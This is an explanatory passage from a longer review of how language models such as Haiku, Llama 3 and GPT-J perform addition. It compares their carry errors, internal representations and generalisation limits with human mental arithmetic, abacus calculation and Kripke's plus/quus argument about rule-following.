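Llama 3 8B writes three digits as a single token. Its errors suggest that it doesn't reliably look ahead by a whole token when adding. It did well when the hundreds digits carried by themselves, but it often got the thousands digit wrong in sums such as 111,382 + 111,634, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and the carry starts in the tens.

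The rule predicts the overall error rate less well than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They count 19 possible totals for two digits, from 0 to 18, of which only 9 is ambiguous, and predict an accuracy of

(18 + ½) / 19 = 97.4%

for the first digit. Gemma scored 97.1%, or 98.0% after one solved example, and Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. But the 19 totals aren't equally likely. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits make 9, so a model that guessed in those cases should be right only about 95% of the time. Gemma did better than that, which suggests that it makes some use of the units.

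The rule also explains why adding more numbers is harder. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, so nine column totals are ambiguous, compared with one for two numbers. For random digits, about 30% of columns are ambiguous instead of 10%. Baeumel and colleagues found that accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the rule predicts. They did not test whether larger models look further ahead.

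### Whether a missed carry shows carrying

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva found that Llama 3 8B's mistakes tend to be close to the correct answer in digits but not in value. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, a model is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers differed from the correct one in a single digit, often not the last one.

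The same pattern appeared when Llama compared two numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when that digit was in the units place and 92% when it was in the hundreds, although numbers that differ in the hundreds are much further apart in value.

These mistakes are good evidence that the model doesn't add by estimating size alone, because near misses such as 834 would then be the most common. They are much weaker evidence that it uses the column method. A missed carry could explain 823, but not 633, which is too low by 200. GPT-J also makes many errors of ten, but they are no more common when the units digits produce a carry. Large round errors even occur in counting, where there are no columns to add. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (May 2026) reports that when Gemini 3.7 Flash miscounted long lists of whole numbers, 32 of its 47 wrong counts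 were exactly 100 too low.

A model that estimated sizes would make the same borderline errors that Bie and colleagues found, so those errors are weaker evidence of carrying than they seem. In 152 + 251 = 403, the first digit depends on whether the rest of the sum, 52 + 51 = 103, reaches 100. When a column totals 10, the sum of the digits from that column rightwards is at most 10% above the amount needed to carry, and when it totals 9, that sum falls short by at most 10%. A model that judged the size of the rest to within 10% would therefore err only at borderline carries, even if it didn't track carries at all. Haiku's rough pathway works in this general way, though nobody has shown that leading models use it for long sums.

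Comparing 152 + 251 with 147 + 255 could help show whether a model looks one column ahead or estimates. In both sums, the last two digits of the numbers add to just over 100 (103 and 102). A model that looks one column ahead should have trouble only with 147 + 255, where the tens digits add to 9, not 10. A model that estimates should have about as much trouble with one as with the other. Bie and colleagues count both as borderline and don't report them separately.

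*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* describes attempts to change a carry inside Olmo 3 7B, an open model, while it was writing out its working. Probes could read the carries from the model's activity. But swapping that activity between sums with and without a carry, using distributed alignment search, gave the expected answer in at most 12.5% of 64 pairs, and direct patching never did. The carry may be spread over parts of the model that the swaps missed, so the experiments leave open whether the model carries.

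### Why longer sums fail more often

Bie and colleagues suggest a simple model of the carry errors. If a sum has n borderline carries and the model gets each one wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

About a fifth of columns are borderline, so a 100-digit sum has about 20 of them, and even a small p has a large effect.

| Length | Borderline carries | p = 1% | p = 5% |
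|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 4 | 96% | 81% |
| 50 digits | 10 | 90% | 60% |
| 100 digits | 20 | 82% | 36% |

To test independence, the researchers selected sums with exactly 15 borderline carries and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often close to the formula's predictions, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models failed at the last borderline carry less often than predicted.

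Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a fixed chance of error per digit doesn't fit accuracy across different lengths. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which could reason in writing. Their explanation is that attention picks up a little irrelevant information from each token, and that the model writes a wrong token once this noise passes a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, the accuracy for numbers of c digits is

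1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)),

where r measures the noise. With r = 0.004, close to their estimate for DeepSeek R1, accuracy stays near 100% for short numbers and then drops quickly. The last column below assumes a fixed chance of error per digit, chosen to give the same accuracy at 10 digits.

| Length | Accumulated noise | Fixed chance per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 digits | over 99.9% | 96% |
| 10 digits | 92% | 92% |
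| 20 digits | 46% | 84% |
| 40 digits | 14% | 71% |

The two studies may be compatible. Bie and colleagues tested independence among sums with the same number of borderline carries, so p could still rise as numbers get longer.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition was too erratic to fit Raju and Netrapalli's formula. It fit once the prompt told the model to list the digits, pair them, add each pair and pass on the carries. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Gemini had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

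A model's error rate would rise with the length of the numbers whether it imitated addition or carried it out unreliably. Someone who got each column right 99% of the time would complete only 37% of 100-column sums without a mistake. A model that imitated familiar sums would also get worse, because long numbers are rarer in its training text. The location of the mistakes is more informative than their rate. They are concentrated at borderline carries, which suggests that the model's method follows the structure of the sum. GPT-5's advantage at multiples of three shows that the method also depends on how the text is split, which makes no difference to the arithmetic.

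In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated errors in execution by telling models exactly what to do. They gave each model a list of words with a number beside each, then named one word at a time, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. Qwen3-32B almost always got the first step right, but within 15 steps its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%.

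When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record, models made more mistakes afterwards. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models learn in training to continue the pattern of a text, so they follow errors with more errors. If so, imitation itself can make execution unreliable. Models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't show this effect.

### Written working and code

Models can add far more numbers when they write out their working. In tests from September 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add even four numbers from the list in one reply without working. DeepSeek R1, the version that reasons in writing, could add over 100, and GPT-5 could add over 2,100.

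Writing out the working helps some models less. In November 2026, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reported that it raised the accuracy of the final version of Olmo 3 7B by only 6.2 percentage points on sums of up to six digits. That figure covers only problems where the model finished its reply both with and without working. Two versions from earlier in its training showed no clear gain. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model that Mohsenvand tested in October 2026, did worse with reasoning because it kept running out of tokens. It solved 3 of 220 sums and products with reasoning, compared with 23 without.

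How a model writes out its working also affects its accuracy. GPT-3.5 did almost as well when it first rewrote a sum with commas as when the sum came with them. When Raju and Netrapalli specified the steps of the addition, their estimate of DeepSeek R1's noise fell from 0.0039 to 0.0010. By their formula, it could then add numbers about twice as long with similar accuracy. They suggest that writing a digit also removes noise, because the next step starts from an exact token rather than from slightly inaccurate internal activity.

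A model that writes out its working can use the column method, so its layers only need to compute small sums. The perfect scores at 100 digits in October 2026 are therefore weak evidence of how those models add when they answer without writing out any steps.

Models can also add long numbers exactly without written working. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (November 2026), an AI agent wrote a procedure for addition directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. In each of ten runs, the altered model immediately gave the correct answer to all 3,000 sums of up to 30 digits. Before these tests, the agent could run the models only on sums of up to 12 digits, of which an unaltered model got about 64% right. The models' design allowed this procedure, but ordinary training evidently hadn't led them to it.

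In the February 2026 tests, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition. It went wrong when it didn't use the script or copied the result incorrectly. When Python did the adding, a correct answer shows only that the model recognised the sum and passed on the right digits.

Mohsenvand's Sketchpad system divides the work the other way. A program lays out the two numbers and shows Qwen3.5-0.8B one column at a time, including any carry. The model gives the column's total, and the program writes it down. After Mohsenvand trained it on all 242 possible columns, the model got all 100 test sums right, including those with 1,000 digits. Without this training and the program, it had got none right. In effect, the model supplies a lookup table of single-column sums and the program keeps the columns in place, so the model can't misalign the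 numbers or miss a carry from a distant column.

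## People adding in their heads

A model that answers 36 + 59 at once is easier to compare with a person adding mentally than with a pupil writing out a column. People have several ways of doing this sum in their heads:

- Splitting both numbers into tens and ones: 30 + 50 = 80, 6 + 9 = 15, and 80 + 15 = 95.
- Jumping from one number in steps: 36 + 50 = 86, then 86 + 9 = 95.
- Rounding and correcting: 36 + 60 = 96, then 96 − 1 = 95.
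- Moving a unit across: 35 + 60 = 95.
- Remembering the whole sum.

Teachers know the first three as split, jump and compensation. According to *Children’s Arithmetic Strategy Use and Strategy Change*, splitting and jumping work for almost any multi-digit sum. *Effects of Working Memory, Strategy Use, and Single-Step Mental Addition* lists most of the same options for 45 + 39, including moving 5 from the 39 to the 45 to make 50 + 34. None of these methods needs the carried 1 in Haiku's explanation. For Haiku's sum, someone who splits the numbers gets 15 from the ones and adds all of it to 80.

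### How often people use each method

Sixty-six French children each solved 96 two-digit sums and explained their method after each one. These are the percentages of sums on which they reported each method.

| Method | Third graders | Fifth graders |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting both numbers, ones first | 83 | 46 |
| Splitting both numbers, tens first | 8 | 31 |
| Remembering the whole sum | 5 | 13 |
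| Moving units across | 2 | 5 |
| Splitting only one number | under 1 | 3 |
| Rounding up and correcting | 1 | 3 |

Splitting both numbers was by far the most common approach in both grades. French schools teach the ones-first version in the first two grades, which probably explains why the younger children relied on it so heavily. One in three third graders used a single method for all 96 sums, compared with two of the 33 fifth graders.

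The children hardly ever rounded up, even though rounding 59 to 60 seems like an obvious shortcut. But the figures cover all the sums, and rounding may be more common when a number is just below a multiple of ten.

Adults use the same range of methods. Lemaire and Callies, in *Children's strategies in complex arithmetic*, found that both adults and children split both numbers more often than just one when adding. In related research, young adults said they remembered the whole answer for only about 6% of two-digit sums, so they rarely rely on memorized sums. The preference for splitting is specific to addition. Heinze, Schwabe and colleagues (2015) report that German pupils typically split numbers to add but jump to subtract, and that most use only the written methods once they have learned them.

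### Identifying a method without asking

These percentages depend on people's accounts of their own thinking, which are less reliable for fast steps than for slow ones. Some other techniques make people reveal intermediate results, and others record something people don't report.

Nys and Content (2010), in *Complex Mental Arithmetic*, had young adults say the result of each step aloud. With some methods, the adults clearly preferred to start from the larger number, whether the sum was 25 + 48 or 48 + 25, so they must have compared the numbers' sizes before calculating. People who were good at mathematics did this more often.

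Sharma, Bashir and Suri (2021), in *Three Addend Addition*, gave adults three single digits to add and required them to enter a partial sum first. For 9 + 7 + 1, entering 10 shows that someone added 9 and 1 first. People often changed the order when this gave a 10 or another easy step, and those with more mathematical education were more likely to do so.

Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, timed 21 students as they added lists of digits in their heads. Lists were easier when the running total reached a multiple of ten, as in 15 + 5. When the students could see two digits at once, they chose the order that made better use of the tens. So people, like models, adapt their methods to the decimal system, but people do some of this by choice, for each sum.

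Eye movements give a more continuous record. *Looking into the Calculating Mind* (2025), a review of eye-tracking research, describes an experiment in which people added three-digit numbers starting from either the hundreds or the ones. They looked longer at the digits they started with, and this pattern was clearer in young adults than in older ones.

### Recalling small sums or counting very fast

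A person who splits 36 + 59 into tens and ones still has to add 6 and 9. Metcalfe (2010) notes that Canadian university students use a procedure for up to 40% of basic additions, such as working out 5 + 3 as 5 + 1 + 1 + 1. This contradicts the traditional view that adults remember these sums because solving them repeatedly in childhood links each problem to its answer.

Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) argue in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory* that adults may solve the smallest sums, such as 3 + 2, by counting so fast that they don't notice it. On this account, people quickly step through a short part of an ordered mental sequence, and can do so only with numbers up to about 4 because attention can't hold more items at once.

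Adults' response times are consistent with counting only for the smallest sums and remembering the rest. When adults added 1 to a number no larger than 4, they took about 28 milliseconds longer with each increase in that number. For somewhat larger numbers, each increase added only about 7 milliseconds. Response times for other sums with totals from 7 to 10 did not rise with size.

Chen and Campbell argued in 2018 that the boundary at 4 isn't real. When they left out sums that make 9 or 10, the time people took rose steadily up to a total of 8. They excluded these because they considered sums to 10 unusually easy to remember and thought sums to 9 might benefit from being close to them. They also offered another explanation for the slowing, that related facts in memory interfere with one another. Thevenot and Barrouillet reply that the excluded sums are needed to test the theory, and that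 interference should also slow the larger sums, but the slowing stops there.

The dispute remains open, according to *Early Engagement of Parietal Cortex for Subtraction Solving Predicts Longitudinal Gains*. A later brain-imaging study of children, *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, found that part of the parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, responds more strongly to the size of very small sums as children get older. The paper's interpretation is that counting becomes automatic rather than being replaced by recall from memory.

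The debate over the smallest sums doesn't settle how people do 6 + 9, because both numbers are above 4. Some adults surely remember that the answer is 15. Others go through ten, taking 1 from the 6 to make 10 + 5, which Neth and Payne describe as a common way to add digits whose total is above ten. Remembering also takes some effort. In *When is working memory important for arithmetic?*, Cragg, Richardson and colleagues (2017) had children and adults add while keeping track of a sequence of sounds or pictures. The extra task interfered with their arithmetic whether they counted, split the numbers or recalled the answer.

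An adult's instant answer to 3 + 2, much like a model's answer to 36 + 59, could come from memory or from a fast procedure. Psychologists still disagree about which it is after decades of timing experiments, but nobody concludes from this that adults only imitate people who can add.

### Exact and approximate number

Haiku's two pathways resemble the two kinds of arithmetic that psychologists distinguish, exact and approximate. But a person calculating exactly gets the whole answer, while Haiku's exact pathway produces only the last digit.

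Brain imaging offers some support for the distinction between approximate and exact calculation in people. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, a review, describes work by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues in which parietal and frontal areas were more active when people approximated. Other areas, including part of the left frontal lobe and the angular gyri (one on each side, towards the back of the brain), were more active when people calculated exactly.

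A common interpretation is that exact arithmetic depends on language and approximation doesn't. *Spatial Ability Explains the Male Advantage in Approximate Arithmetic* describes an experiment in which bilingual students trained on exact and approximate problems in two languages. The language of training mattered for exact answers but not for approximate ones.

Brain injuries provide some similar evidence. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* compared the location of patients' brain damage with their difficulties. Damage to language areas on the left side was associated with trouble handling exact numbers, but the association was no longer significant after accounting for the severity of patients' language impairment. The damage may therefore affect exact numbers by impairing language, or the two abilities may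 simply rely on neighbouring parts of the brain. Accounting for language impairment made little difference to the results for approximation.

Languages with few number words provide another test. Speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with number words only up to about five, can add large quantities approximately but have trouble with exact answers beyond that range. Such studies depend on an accurate record of a language's number words. Earlier accounts gave Awetý only five or ten, but *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language* (da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues, 2026) found that it has a shared counting system with twenty expressions.

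The link with language may be weaker for a sum like 36 + 59. *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic* (2025) found no connection between exact multi-digit arithmetic and the brain's language network. It suggests that earlier studies found one because they used single digits, whose sums people can remember in words. This fits a study of 28 adults described in the review of arithmetical cognition. The angular gyrus was most active when they said they had remembered the answer, and a wider network was active when they said they had calculated it. The apparent difference between exact and approximate arithmetic may therefore partly be a difference between remembering and calculating.

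Even if the two abilities are separate, people might not combine them in a single sum as Haiku does. The eye-tracking evidence is mixed. In one experiment, adults solved problems such as 53 + 16, said the answer, and then found its place on a line from 0 to 100. Their gaze suggested a rough first guess followed by a correction. But they had already said the answer, so the guess could have been about its position on the line rather than the sum.

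In another experiment, adults checked sums such as 18 + 27. They seemed to begin by adding the ones exactly to see whether there was a carry, rather than by making a rough estimate. In a third, people's gaze moved slightly to the right soon after they heard that they would have to add instead of subtract, though only on problems that needed a carry or a borrow. The researchers think this shift of attention may help narrow down the possible answers, but they didn't show that it does. If they are right, it is the closest human counterpart in these studies to Haiku's rough pathway.

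### Odd and even answers

People can also use a single property of an answer, such as whether it is odd or even, without knowing the answer. *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* explains that they usually reject 6 × 4 = 23 faster than 6 × 4 = 22. 23 is closer to the correct answer, 24, but it is odd and the answer should be even.

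Psychologists have reported a similar effect for sums. An even number plus an odd number is always odd, so the last digits alone are enough to tell that 36 + 59 = 94 is wrong. The same check doesn't rule out 93, which is also wrong but is odd.

This check is a heuristic like those in Llama 3, since it excludes half of all numbers but can't pick out 95. It uses the same information as a circle of period 2. The experiments show people applying it to answers they were given, but not using oddness to produce an answer, as Llama 3.1 seems to do with its two neurons of period 2. People could also work out 95 first and then find 94 more jarring than 93, although that would not easily explain why they reject 94 quickly.

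### Adding on an imagined abacus

People who train for years on an abacus can learn to add by imagining one. On a Japanese abacus, each column has one bead worth 5 and four beads worth 1. To add 59 to 36, the user first adds 5 to the 3 in the tens column, making 8. The ones column shows 6 and has no room for 9 more, so the user takes away 1 there and adds 1 to the tens column. The beads now show 95, and the user didn't need to know that 6 + 9 is 15.

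Several findings suggest that experts work this way in their heads. Neth and Payne cite research in which experts' solution times depended on the number of bead movements, and their errors were those a misplaced bead would cause. For example, leaving out the 5-bead in the ones column would turn 95 into 90. *A comparison of mental arithmetic performance in time and frequency domains* describes a study in which 54 abacus operators tried to remember digits. More skilled operators were disturbed less by a spoken distraction and more by a visual one. In later work with 38 people, Frank and Barner proposed that users hold each column as a separate unit in visual memory. According to *Sequential Neural Processes in Abacus Mental Addition*, some trained users also move their fingers while calculating.

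*Abacus in the Brain* (2012) followed a skilled abacus user who temporarily lost her mental abacus after a stroke on the right side of the brain. Six months later, mental calculation activated areas involved in language. By 13 months, her mental abacus was stable again and the activity had shifted to areas involved in vision and space. She also said she had switched from calculating in words to calculating in images. This is only one patient, but her case suggests that a person can do the same kind of sum through different brain activity.

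It is hard to define a non-human method of adding, because one person's method can look strange to another. For example, an abacus user's bead movements would look strange to someone who splits numbers into tens and ones.

### Where people and models match

The table compares the main features of the models' methods with what psychologists know about people.

| Feature | In models | In people |
|---|---|---|
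| Breaking up the sum | Established | Established |
| Remembering small facts | Good evidence in Haiku | Established, but disputed for the smallest sums |
| Using rough size | Established in Haiku and GPT-2 | Established for estimates, unclear for exact sums |
| Using the last digit or oddness alone | Established | Established for checking answers |
| Working on several parts at once | Established in Haiku | Unlikely for the main steps, unknown within a step |
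| Adding up many weak votes | Good evidence in Llama 3 | Unknown |
| Placing numbers on circles | Established in GPT-J and Llama 3.1 | Unknown |

People and Haiku both split the sum into parts, but the parts work differently. When people split 36 + 59, they get 80 and 15, two exact amounts that add up to the answer. Haiku's "near 92" and "ends in 5" each only narrow down the answer. A person who rounded 36 + 59 to about 90 and noted that the answer must end in 5 would be doing something similar, but the French children didn't report this method.

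Success can also depend on how a problem is presented. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic* (2025) surveyed 1,436 children who work in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them handled complex calculations at work, but they couldn't solve problems that were no harder in the abstract form used at school. Llama 3.1 similarly did much worse on a question about the month of a birth than on the standard month questions. The causes may be unrelated, but the children's results are a good reason not to treat such failures as proof that a person or a model cannot add.

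### Which differences are real

The best-supported difference between people and Haiku is that Haiku works on several parts of a sum at once. It works on the answer's size and last digit within the same forward pass. People can say their partial results aloud one after another, their gaze moves from digit to digit as the method requires, and the fifth graders in the French study took about 11 seconds per sum. But Haiku also does some steps in order, since it combines 6 and 9 before it reaches "ends in 5". And a model that writes out its working takes steps one at a time, much like a person who calculates aloud.

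The contrast may disappear within a single human step. If Chen and Campbell are right that related facts interfere with one another, then trying to remember 6 + 9 activates several facts at once, and the strongest determines the answer. That is more like how Llama 3 weighs competing answers than like looking up one entry in a table. But the competition would be among a few stored facts, and the theory doesn't address whether thousands of neurons each contribute a weak rule.

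To establish that people lack such votes, researchers would need to see what individual neurons do during addition. Response times and eye movements can't show this, and neither can the brain imaging described here, which averages over very large numbers of neurons. Researchers found the rules in Llama 3 by recording every neuron on every problem and then switching neurons off, and nobody can do that to a person.

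The same limit applies to circles. People seem to connect numbers with positions in space, often with small numbers on the left and large ones on the right, which is more like GPT-J's line than its circles. The preference for round tens shows that the decimal system shapes human addition, but years of practice in making tens would explain it without any circle. Neither finding counts against a circular code for last digits, because a brain could use both a line and circles, as GPT-J does. Evidence for such a code would be a group of neurons that responds alike to 5, 15 and 25, with a response that moves steadily round a circle as the last digit rises and returns to its start after 9.

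## Whether correct answers on familiar sums show the rule of addition

People usually check someone's answers to judge whether they can add. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke set out an argument that no number of correct answers shows which rule a person is following. The argument applies to language models too.

### Plus and quus

Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should have been 5, because the person has always used "+" for a different function, quus:

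x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57; otherwise 5.

Every sum the person has ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. (By this definition, 36 quus 59 is also 5.)

The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but questions which function the person meant by "+", even granting them a perfect memory of past sums, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains. The sceptic asks for a fact that makes the function addition rather than quus. If someone answers that the person learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, the sceptic can reply that "count" meant "quount", which departs from counting wherever quus departs from addition. The sceptic can treat any further rule in the same way.

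Kripke's argument requires only a finite number of past cases and a rule that covers infinitely many. It applies to both people and machines, because a person's schooling, a model's training text and any test of either are all finite. Kripke thought it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything by "+", but it is difficult to say what rules out quus, a function that matches addition in all the past cases and differs in some others.

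### Dispositions, simplicity and agreement

One reply is that the person would have said 125 all along if anyone had asked. On this view, to mean addition is to be disposed to give the sum. But people's dispositions are finite too, so the sceptic can redefine quus to depart from addition only for numbers too long for anyone to take in. Imagining a person with a much larger brain and a longer life doesn't settle this, because nobody knows what such a person would say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Simon Blackburn's argument that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay on the way there, and Paul Boghossian's answer that the glass could break there without changing its nature, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to take in such numbers.

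Mistakes are a further problem for the view that people's dispositions determine which rule they follow. Someone who never carries will answer 28 to 19 + 19. On this view, that person is correctly following a rule of addition without carrying, rather than adding badly. A model that always answered 85 to 36 + 59 would be correct in the same sense. Jared Warren proposed in 2020 to count only what people stably do when they are clear-headed and nothing interferes. Critics reply that this doesn't show those answers are correct unless we already know what the person means.

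David Lewis appealed to simplicity, arguing that quus is a less natural thing to mean because it needs a separate clause for large numbers. Boghossian sees no obvious sense in which one mathematical function is more natural than another, and people seem to know what they mean without comparing hypotheses. Training can favour simpler methods in networks, as it seems to have done in the remainder networks. But a method that is simple for a network may not be what we would call addition. For example, Quirke and Barez's one-layer network learned a method that looks only two columns to the right.

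In his own solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, Kripke describes when a community may say that someone means addition, instead of looking for a fact inside the person. The person's answers must agree with everyone else's often enough, especially on simple sums, and the wrong ones should usually look like slips in the same procedure. An answer of 115 to 68 + 57 would pass as a slip, but 5 wouldn't. Leading models do fairly well by this standard, since many of their errors on long sums are missed carries or misaligned columns.

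Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, object that other people continually correct a speaker, while a model under test faces only a fixed set of questions. They add that this practice of correction determines which answers are right but doesn't explain what ability produces them. The first point is weaker, because users do correct models and developers can train on those corrections.

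### Calculating machines

The problem also applies to an adding machine, even though its parts might seem to embody the rule. Kripke discussed machines in a footnote to his 1982 book and in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) summarises. Every real machine has limited storage, sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down, so the outputs of a multiplying machine also fit "nultiplication", which gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise.

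What counts as a malfunction depends on what the machine is supposed to do, so we can't show that it multiplies by saying that it would multiply any two numbers if it never malfunctioned. Failing at N is a fault if the machine is meant to multiply, but correct if it is meant to nultiply. For a calculator, the designers' intentions settle which it is meant to do. Kripke argues that nothing would settle this for a machine that had fallen from the sky, or for a brain that nobody designed.

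Like a calculator, a language model has developers who want correct sums, so by their standard 85 is a wrong answer to 36 + 59. But as with a brain, no one designed its method of adding, and the first stage of its training rewards predicting text, including any wrong sums in it.

Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, uses a much simpler device, a conductor that passes on up to ten voltage pulses and outputs nothing if it receives more. It could be a limited device for returning the number it was given, or a perfect device for a function that returns the number up to ten and zero above that. Looking inside the conductor doesn't show which it is, since the same physical steps fit both descriptions.

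Edward Stabler, who devised the example, argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the usual account of computing can answer Kripke without circular reasoning. He held that physical laws guarantee the conductor would pass on any number of pulses if it operated normally for long enough. Ramos-Díaz, following Jeff Buechner, replies that calling its operation normal already assumes which function the device is meant to compute. He concludes that human reasoning must involve something beyond the physical. If brains are physical, however, the argument applies to people as much as to models.

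### One digit beyond the training sums

Barman and colleagues also tested how far addition extends in practice. They trained several small language models on 50,000 sums each, with numbers up to a fixed length, then gave them longer numbers to add. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
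|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column codes | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

With so few training sums, the models can't have been recalling whole answers. They had learned something general about adding, yet most of it failed with one or two more digits. (Two older models, GPT-2 small and OPT-125M, got only 30% and 36% right even at the trained lengths.)

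The plus/quus problem implies nothing about how a person or model will behave, although Barman and colleagues write that it predicts this collapse. Kripke's sceptic accepts that the person will answer 125. The sceptic's argument would apply equally to a model that added correctly at every length anyone tried, as Barman and colleagues recognise when they say that no finite set of successes establishes a rule. The collapse is ordinary evidence about the range of sums on which a learned method works.

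In the last row, the researchers gave Qwen a code for each digit's column. The codes line up the digits but contain nothing about carrying. Adding them raised accuracy on numbers one or two digits longer from zero to 73%, so the original failure may have come largely from matching up the columns rather than from adding them.

### A missing last digit

The researchers then looked for remainders inside their trained Llama-3.2-1B. They trained simple probes on three quarters of 12,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 and tested them on the rest. At the position where the answer begins, the probes identified the last digit of the first number 87.0% of the time and the last digit of the second 98.1% of the time, but they could barely identify the last digit of the sum.

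| Remainder of the sum after division by | Chance | Ordinary training | With added number signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

The ordinary model seems to have brought the inputs together without adding them, but it must do more than that if it gets these sums right. Llama 3 models write up to three digits as one token. In about half of these sums the answer has four digits, so the model can leave the last digit for a later token, but in the other half the first token has to include it. The model may represent that digit in a form that a simple probe can't read, or it may do badly on these short sums, for which Barman and colleagues report no separate accuracy. The result also doesn't hold for Llama models in general, since Feucht and colleagues found circles for the sum in the larger Llama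 3.1 8B.

The last column comes from a version that received extra signals about each number's size and its position on circles. Its training also rewarded it for making facts such as carries readable, which partly explains why the probes did so much better. It still got only 26.7% of sums right when the numbers were one or two digits too long, and 0.1% when they were three or four digits too long. Barman and colleagues conclude that containing the right information isn't enough for a model to extend the rule. They acknowledge that longer numbers test a model's ability to represent the numbers as well as its ability to add them.

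### Unfamiliar bases and rare numbers

Besides using longer numbers, researchers can make sums unfamiliar by changing the base. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models to add two-digit numbers in bases such as 9 and 11. In base 11, a column carries when it reaches 11, so 36 + 59 is 94. Someone who knows the column method only has to change when to carry. GPT-4 was almost always right in base 10 but did much worse in the other bases.

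This was good evidence that GPT-4's method depended on base 10, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 had memorised its answers. A circle of period 10 adds the last digits of any two numbers correctly in base 10 but gives the wrong digit in base 11. A calculator with no setting for other bases also fails this test.

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues reported in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) that GPT-J was better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in its training text. On some tasks, its accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth.

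Recall would explain why a model does better on sums with common numbers, but so would a general method of addition if the model had learned rare numbers poorly. GPT-J represents numbers as points on circles, and it may place rare ones less exactly. In a small Llama 3 model, correcting the representations of four numbers reduced errors on sums that used them, which supports the second explanation. A better test of recall would compare common sums with rare sums whose individual numbers are equally common.

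In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) made a different change, replacing the digits with other symbols. Twelve models got between 73.8% and 99.8% of ordinary sums right, but at most 7.5% with the new symbols. Most people could do such a sum with a pencil and a key to the symbols. The models' methods evidently depended on the usual digits. This is a real limit on what they had learned, though the methods might still be general for ordinary numbers.

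These results describe older models. On newer ones, such tests would be most informative when the model answers immediately, because a model that writes out its working can translate the problem into ordinary numbers, add them and translate back.

### When a failure is only a limit

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows, from performance, which also depends on memory and attention. Most people know how to add but can't add two 35-digit numbers in their heads. With a pencil they would get most of the digits right. So a failure on a long sum shows that an adder lacks the rule only if nothing else explains the failure.

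One way to check is to remove the suspected limit without supplying the rule. Column codes do this for the small Qwen model, and commas did it for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The program that laid out each column for Qwen3.5-0.8B also kept track of the carries, so it supplied part of the rule.

Barman and colleagues gave models the rule in the prompt. The models had to add the last digits and the carry, record the result, remove those digits and repeat, writing down the state after every step. Qwen3-32B, with its separate reasoning mode turned off, got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's score fell from 82 to zero. The rule still helped Qwen3-32B with 35-digit numbers, since it got only 26 right when it answered directly.

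The written steps were often wrong even when the sum was right. Qwen3-32B got 90 five-digit sums right but wrote correct steps for only 24 of them. For 55900 + 40560, it wrote zero as the new digit at every step and ended in a state that would give 100000, yet it correctly answered 96460. It must have found that answer some other way, much as Haiku reached 95 without the carry it described. Although the experiment is a fair test of whether the model can follow a supplied procedure, it is therefore a poor test of whether the model has its own.

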